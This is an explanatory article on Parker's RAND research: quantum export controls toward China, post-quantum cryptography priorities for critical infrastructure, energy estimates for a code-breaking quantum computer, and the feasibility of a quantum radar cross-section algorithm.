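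Parker supported the existing controls on quantum sensors, whose military uses are clearer and easier to separate from civilian ones. He regarded restrictions on particular organizations, such as those the Commerce Department had imposed on the Hefei laboratory in 2021, as low-risk. In his testimony he accepted that broad controls might be justified if they were "directly tied to a concrete military capability". The 2022 study had suggested reconsidering controls on quantum computers once useful applications such as code-breaking were closer.

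The main objection is that by the time a military use is obvious, a rival may already have the equipment and the people who know how to use it. Parker's description of China as a fast follower strengthens this objection, since a country that is good at copying gains most from seeing what others do. But the Hefei team could learn about Google's design from a scientific paper, and US export rules generally do not cover published research, so controls on hardware would not have kept the design secret.

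The comparison with computer chips also gives some support for controls. Parker wrote in 2023 that the October 2022 restrictions had been quite effective at disrupting Chinese chip production. But China's chip factories depended on known machines from a few foreign suppliers. Quantum computing had no settled design, so there was no equivalent list of machines to withhold.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department went ahead with a rule requiring a licence to export quantum computers with 34 or more qubits and low enough error rates, as well as some of the specialized refrigerators, amplifiers and chips used in them. The department addressed two of Parker's practical concerns. It coordinated the controls with allies, exempting exports to countries with equivalent rules, and it gave a general licence for sharing knowledge with foreign staff in the United States, with some reporting requirements.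 But the rule does not meet his main condition, because the 34-qubit threshold restricts a general capability long before the military use of breaking modern encryption is possible. In 2023 he had cited an estimate that this would take about 20 million qubits.

Events since then mostly fit his description of China. In December 2024 Google announced Willow, a 105-qubit processor on which adding qubits to the error-correction scheme reduced the error rate. The Hefei researchers published results from their own 105-qubit processor in March 2025 and matched Google's error-correction milestone in December 2025. They also extended China's lead in QKD, using a small satellite to share keys between China and South Africa, almost 13,000 kilometres apart. None of this shows whether the controls are working, because nobody knows how fast China would have moved without them.

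The case for waiting is nonetheless weaker than it was when Parker testified to the commission that the most important applications were probably at least five to ten years away. If the Center for a New American Security's more recent forecast is right, the reassessment he recommended will soon be due.

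## What quantum computers could do to encryption and radar, 2022 to 2026

Code-breaking is the use of quantum computers that worries governments most, and much of Parker's work since 2022 is about it. His biography for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission lists promoting post-quantum cryptography as one of his two main areas of quantum research, alongside the national comparisons.

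### How a quantum computer would break encryption

Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key encryption. A computer publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a private key that unlocks it. In the RSA system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who found the primes could work out the private key. The product is commonly 2,048 bits long, or about 617 decimal digits, and no ordinary computer can factor a number that large. Elliptic-curve encryption, the other common system, relies on a different problem that is also too hard for ordinary computers.

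In 1994 the computer scientist Peter Shor discovered a quantum algorithm that would solve both problems quickly. To factor 15, for example, one can choose a smaller number such as 7 and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders repeat in the cycle 7, 4, 13, 1, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49, and its neighbors, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15. For a 617-digit number the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer could hold all the powers in one superposition and make the amplitudes cancel except at values that reveal the period.

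An attacker with a cryptanalytically relevant quantum computer, one large and reliable enough to break real keys, could read private messages and forge the digital signatures that computers use to check who sent a command or software update. The attacker can't forge signatures until the machine exists, but can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. Better encryption introduced in the meantime won't protect the recorded copies.

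### Which infrastructure needs help first

Michael Vermeer had led an earlier RAND study of the threat. In RAND's *Future Quantum Computers May Pose Threat to Today's Most-Secure Communications* (2020), he said the United States very likely had enough time to avert a disaster, but only if it began preparing immediately.

In *Preparing for Post-Quantum Critical Infrastructure*, Vermeer, Parker and Kochhar (2022) then examined which parts of the country's infrastructure were most exposed. The National Risk Management Center of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsored the work, which was done at RAND's research center for homeland security. Ajay Kochhar had also worked on the comparison with China.

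The team assessed 55 "national critical functions", such as generating electricity, supplying water and providing medical care. They rated each one on urgency, how widely systems would have to change and the cost to each organization, and combined these ratings with other factors to set its priority for government help. They rated six functions as high priority, 15 as medium and 34 as low.

The three most important functions were internet services, identity management, and information technology products, because everyone else depends on them. A hospital or water company cannot install new encryption until its suppliers offer it. The team therefore thought a few changes by a fairly small number of suppliers could remove much of the risk, although thousands of organizations would eventually have to upgrade.

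Eighteen functions rely heavily on industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and generators. Most of these functions received a low priority, partly because operators increasingly protect the control systems with several layers of security. But industrial networks are becoming more connected to office networks and adopting the same public-key encryption. Vermeer, Heitzenrater and colleagues, including Parker and Alvin Moon, examined that problem separately in *Evaluating Cryptographic Vulnerabilities Created by Quantum Computing in Industrial Control Systems* (2023).

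The 2022 team was less worried about recorded data than many warnings about quantum computers suggest. Intercepting and storing traffic for years is expensive, and they thought only a few functions handled data valuable enough to justify the expense. CISA used the team's findings in its August 2022 guidance, *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The ratings were high-level judgments, however, and the team acknowledged that it was not yet clear which parts of the upgrade would be hardest.

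### The case for moving early

For most organizations, the main reason to start early is that replacing encryption takes so long. Vermeer, Parker and Kochhar noted that several earlier changes of encryption standard each took more than 15 years to reach nearly everyone, and they expected this one to be harder. Suppose an agency needs 15 years to upgrade and its records must stay secret for another ten. If a code-breaking quantum computer arrives in 20 years, the agency will be five years late even if it starts today.

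Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm solves quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued its first standards for it on August 13, 2024. In a comment to Breaking Defense, which RAND reproduced in *‘No time to waste’* (2024), Parker called this "the starting gun" for what might be the largest overhaul of US government communications since the internet arrived. The Pentagon has since written its own strategy for the change, which treats the quantum threat as "existential", according to DefenseScoop's *Uncertain quantum future presents ‘existential threat’ to US military missions, DOD warns*.

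Parker is concerned that U.S. allies may choose incompatible defenses. In *U.S.-Allied Militaries Must Prepare for the Quantum Threat to Cryptography*, published by Just Security, probably in 2025, he urged them to announce whether they would use post-quantum cryptography, quantum key distribution (QKD) or both. British, French, German, Dutch, Swedish and Czech agencies had said they preferred post-quantum cryptography. South Korea was pursuing both and had already connected 48 government departments over an 800-kilometre QKD network.

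The two methods can work together, but a military that distrusts one of them may forbid using it to protect secrets. If a network mixes them, it is hard to guarantee that a message will never pass through the forbidden part. Parker asked, for example, whether the National Security Agency, which opposes QKD, would let American forces share secrets with an ally that uses it.

He took no position in the article on which method is technically better, although he had given Congress's China commission several reasons to doubt QKD. He also saw reasons to keep options open, which is somewhat at odds with his request for early clarity, though a government could at least say which options it has ruled out. He thought the threat might still be 15 years away, but that a deliberate upgrade would cost much less than a rushed one.

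### The electricity needed to break a key

While working on recommendations for CISA, Parker wondered who could run a code-breaking quantum computer against a target such as a chemical plant. He found that researchers usually described such machines by their number of qubits and seldom by the money or energy they would require, according to Physics Today's *How much electricity does a quantum computer need?* (2026). Parker and Vermeer (2023) tried to fill this gap in *Estimating the Energy Requirements to Operate a Cryptanalytically Relevant Quantum Computer*, also written for CISA's risk center.

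They multiplied the number of qubits, the running time and the average power per qubit. They took the first two from a 2021 estimate by Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå that 20 million superconducting qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in about seven hours. Almost all of those qubits are there to correct errors. Individual qubits lose their information quickly, so the machine spreads each reliable "logical" qubit over more than a thousand physical ones.

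Parker and Vermeer found no published figure for the power per qubit, so they estimated it from existing machines. Google's 53-qubit Sycamore computer had used about 26 kilowatts in 2019, nearly all of it for cooling. A D-Wave computer used about the same with more than 5,000 qubits of a different kind, which suggested that power use depends on the refrigerator and hardly at all on the number of qubits. IBM was planning a refrigerator that could hold 4,158 qubits, and they assumed that it too would use 26 kilowatts.

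| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power per qubit | 26 kilowatts ÷ 4,158 qubits | 6.25 watts |
| Power of the whole machine | 6.25 watts × 20 million qubits | 125 megawatts |
| Energy to break one key | 125 megawatts × 7.1 hours | About 890 megawatt-hours |
| Electricity cost per key | 890 megawatt-hours × 7.19 cents per kilowatt-hour | About $64,000 |

This machine would use about a quarter of the power that a typical coal-fired power station produces. Parker and Vermeer called the estimate extremely rough and could not tell whether it was too high or too low. Larger refrigerators would reduce the power per qubit, but the ordinary computers needed for error correction would add to it. Parker and Vermeer also left out liquid helium, staff, maintenance and the enormous cost of building the machine.

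They concluded that for a significant time after the first such computer appeared, only governments and similarly well-funded organizations would be able to run one. The stronger evidence for this is the machine's size, since it would need the equivalent of about 4,800 of IBM's planned refrigerators working together. The $64,000 is not enough to establish it, because a criminal group might pay that much for a valuable key.

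### How later estimates change the result

The estimated size of the quantum computer needed had been falling for years. In 2009 researchers thought that breaking an RSA key would take 6.5 billion qubits and 410 days. In May 2025 Gidney reduced the number of qubits to under one million without assuming better hardware, in exchange for a running time of about five days. The right-hand column below combines the newer figures with Parker and Vermeer's power per qubit and electricity price.

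| | 2021 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | 20 million | 1 million |
| Time per key | 7.1 hours | About 5 days |
| Power | 125 megawatts | About 6 megawatts |
| Electricity cost per key | $64,000 | About $54,000 |
| Keys broken in a year | About 1,200 | About 70 |

The cost per key hardly changes, because the smaller machine runs for much longer. But it draws one-twentieth of the power, less than the Summit supercomputer drew in one 2020 comparison. A machine this size would be easier to build and hide, though its owner would have to choose targets more carefully.

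*Quantum computers need vastly fewer resources than thought to break vital encryption* (Goodin, 2026) reported that two independent papers in March 2026 similarly reduced the estimated resources needed to break elliptic-curve encryption. One of the papers used neutral atoms as qubits. Parker and Vermeer's figure of 6.25 watts does not apply to that design, because neutral-atom machines use most of their energy on lasers rather than extreme cooling.

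The power per qubit may also depend on choices that engineers have not yet made. Physics Today described a 2023 model in which running superconducting qubits slightly warmer, and correcting the additional errors, sometimes reduced the total energy. The engineer Olivier Ezratty made rough projections of the power that six companies' designs would need with 4,000 logical qubits each, and they ranged from under one megawatt to over 100. Researchers still use the RAND figures as a reference point, for example in *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026).

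### Could anyone build one in secret?

The worst case would be a hostile government secretly reading other countries' messages for years. Parker argued that this was extremely unlikely in *When a Quantum Computer Is Able to Break Our Encryption*, a Lawfare article of September 13, 2023. He began with Google's 2019 quantum supremacy result, which most specialists had read before its official announcement because a NASA employee accidentally put a draft online for a few hours.

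He gave four reasons:

- Companies are racing to build the best quantum computers and have to advertise what they can do, so a secret project would need to stay far ahead of a well-funded industry.
- Few people work at the forefront of the field, and others would notice if many of them stopped publishing, as happened during the Manhattan Project.
- A machine that uses 125 megawatts is hard to hide.
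- Commercial uses such as modelling chemical catalysts will probably need smaller machines than code-breaking does, so companies should get there first and announce it.

Parker expected the second reason to weaken as the industry grew. The 2025 estimate has since weakened the third, because many data centres use more than six megawatts. It may also have undermined the fourth. Parker cited an analysis in which modelling a catalyst needed only a fifth as many qubits as code-breaking. If that analysis assumed about 20 million qubits for code-breaking, the catalyst would need about four million, which is more than the 2025 estimate for code-breaking. Chemistry would then come before code-breaking, as he expected, only if the estimates for chemistry have fallen by a similar factor.

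Competition from industry is still a good reason to doubt that anyone could build the machine unnoticed. Parker's practical advice does not depend on the other reasons. He wanted organizations with sensitive data to prepare for the upgrade immediately, because recorded messages are at risk even if the machine is built publicly. He also asked officials not to suggest that a secret machine might already exist unless they had evidence.

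### A quantum algorithm for radar

Parker later made a similar estimate for a different military use of quantum computers, examining whether they could help to calculate radar cross sections. He wrote the paper, *Assessing the Practical Feasibility of the Clader-Jacobs-Sprouse Quantum Algorithm*, with Nicholas O'Donoughue, Moon and Nicolas Robles, who had commented on a draft of the energy paper. The National Defense Research Institute paid for the work from its exploratory research funds, and RAND published it on February 24, 2026.

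An object's radar cross section, expressed as an area, measures how strongly the object reflects radar. It depends on the object's shape and materials and on the radar's frequency and direction. Designers of stealth aircraft try to make it small, and radar operators use it to recognize drones, missiles and space debris. A quantum computer would only do the calculation, and the radar itself is ordinary, unlike the quantum radar that Parker discussed in his testimony.

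One way to calculate a cross section is to divide the space around the object into a mesh of small cells. The unknowns are the electric field strengths along the edges of the mesh. The laws of electromagnetism relate each unknown to its neighbours, so a mesh with N edges gives N linear equations. The standard method on an ordinary computer takes time proportional to N, and a single run of radar-modelling software can last hours or days. Engineers need many runs to cover different angles and frequencies.

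A quantum computer could store the unknowns much more compactly. The state of 29 qubits has 537 million amplitudes, which could hold the field values for a mesh with hundreds of millions of edges. In 2008 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found a way to solve some systems of equations in this form. But loading the equations into the machine and reading out all the answers usually takes long enough to cancel the speedup.

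David Clader, Bryan Jacobs and Chad Sprouse showed in 2013 that the radar problem avoids this obstacle. On a regular mesh, the computer can calculate each coefficient as needed, and the engineer wants only one number at the end, the cross section. They also rearranged the equations to make them less sensitive to small errors. The running time then grows with the logarithm of N, which specialists call an exponential speedup over the standard method. If the mesh has a thousand times as many edges, the standard method takes a thousand times as long, but the quantum algorithm takes only a fixed amount longer.

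### Ten million times the age of the universe

The size of the mesh is only one part of the running time. The full formula is roughly

steps = C × κ × d⁷ × (1/ε²) × log N

where κ measures how sensitive the equations are to errors, d is the largest number of unknowns in any one equation, ε is the acceptable error in the answer, and C is a constant. The seventh power makes d especially important. It is 7 for a flat mesh of squares and 33 for a mesh of cubes, so moving to three dimensions makes the algorithm about 50,000 times slower for the same number of edges.

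To estimate C, the team used a detailed 2017 study by Artur Scherer and colleagues. Scherer's group had considered a toy problem in two dimensions, a metal square two metres wide in the middle of a mesh with 332 million edges. They counted 1.8 × 10²⁹ steps. Parker and colleagues turned that number into years as follows:

1. With κ = 10,000, d = 7 and ε = 0.01, everything in the formula except C multiplies to 1.62 × 10¹⁵.
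2. Dividing 1.8 × 10²⁹ by this gives a C of about 1.11 × 10¹⁴ steps.
3. Each step might take 25 microseconds, the speed of the code-breaking machine in Gidney's 2025 paper, so C alone amounts to about 88 years.
4. Multiplying 88 years by 1.62 × 10¹⁵ gives about 140 quadrillion years, or 10 million times the age of the universe.

The report's summary gives 100 million times, but its main text and the arithmetic both give 10 million.

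Scherer's group suspected that the running time depends more strongly on κ, d and ε than the formula implies. If so, part of the enormous constant varies with those quantities, and the formula is a poor guide to other radar problems. The total for the toy problem would not change, since it is the number of steps multiplied by 25 microseconds. But it may be too low, because such a long calculation would need more error correction and therefore slower steps.

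The algorithm spends most of its time on Hamiltonian simulation, a procedure that calculates how a quantum system changes over time. The algorithm treats the radar equations as if they described such a system. Scherer's version runs the procedure nearly 200,000 times, one after another, and divides each run into trillions of small time steps. It also recalculates the equations' coefficients more than 10²⁰ times, taking over 100 million steps each time.

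### Why the team did not rule it out

The team saw several ways to shorten the calculation. Scherer's group had already noted that newer methods of Hamiltonian simulation could make it 100,000 times faster, and researchers have improved them further since. A 2017 algorithm by Andrew Childs, Robin Kothari and Rolando Somma might reduce the extra computation needed for greater precision. If it works for the radar equations, it could shorten the calculation for the toy problem by a factor of about 20, according to the formula. Switching from squares to triangles would cut the time by about nine tenths.

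The circuits that calculate the coefficients were also inefficient. Scherer's group had received the calculation as Matlab code, rewritten it in another programming language and then converted that into quantum circuits. The group thought writing the circuits by hand would make them at most five to ten times smaller, but Parker's team expected a larger improvement.

Even after the 100,000-fold gain, the radar calculation would still take about 100 times the age of the universe. Between 2009 and 2021, researchers cut the combined qubits and time needed for code-breaking by a factor of about 400,000. A further gain of that size would bring the radar calculation down to a few million years. The toy problem is also much easier than the calculation for a real aircraft in three dimensions, and someone may yet find a faster method for ordinary computers.

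Parker and colleagues advised research funders to expect no quick breakthrough and to follow progress in Hamiltonian simulation. Drug companies are investing in it because they hope to model molecules, so the advance that makes the radar algorithm practical could come from medical research.
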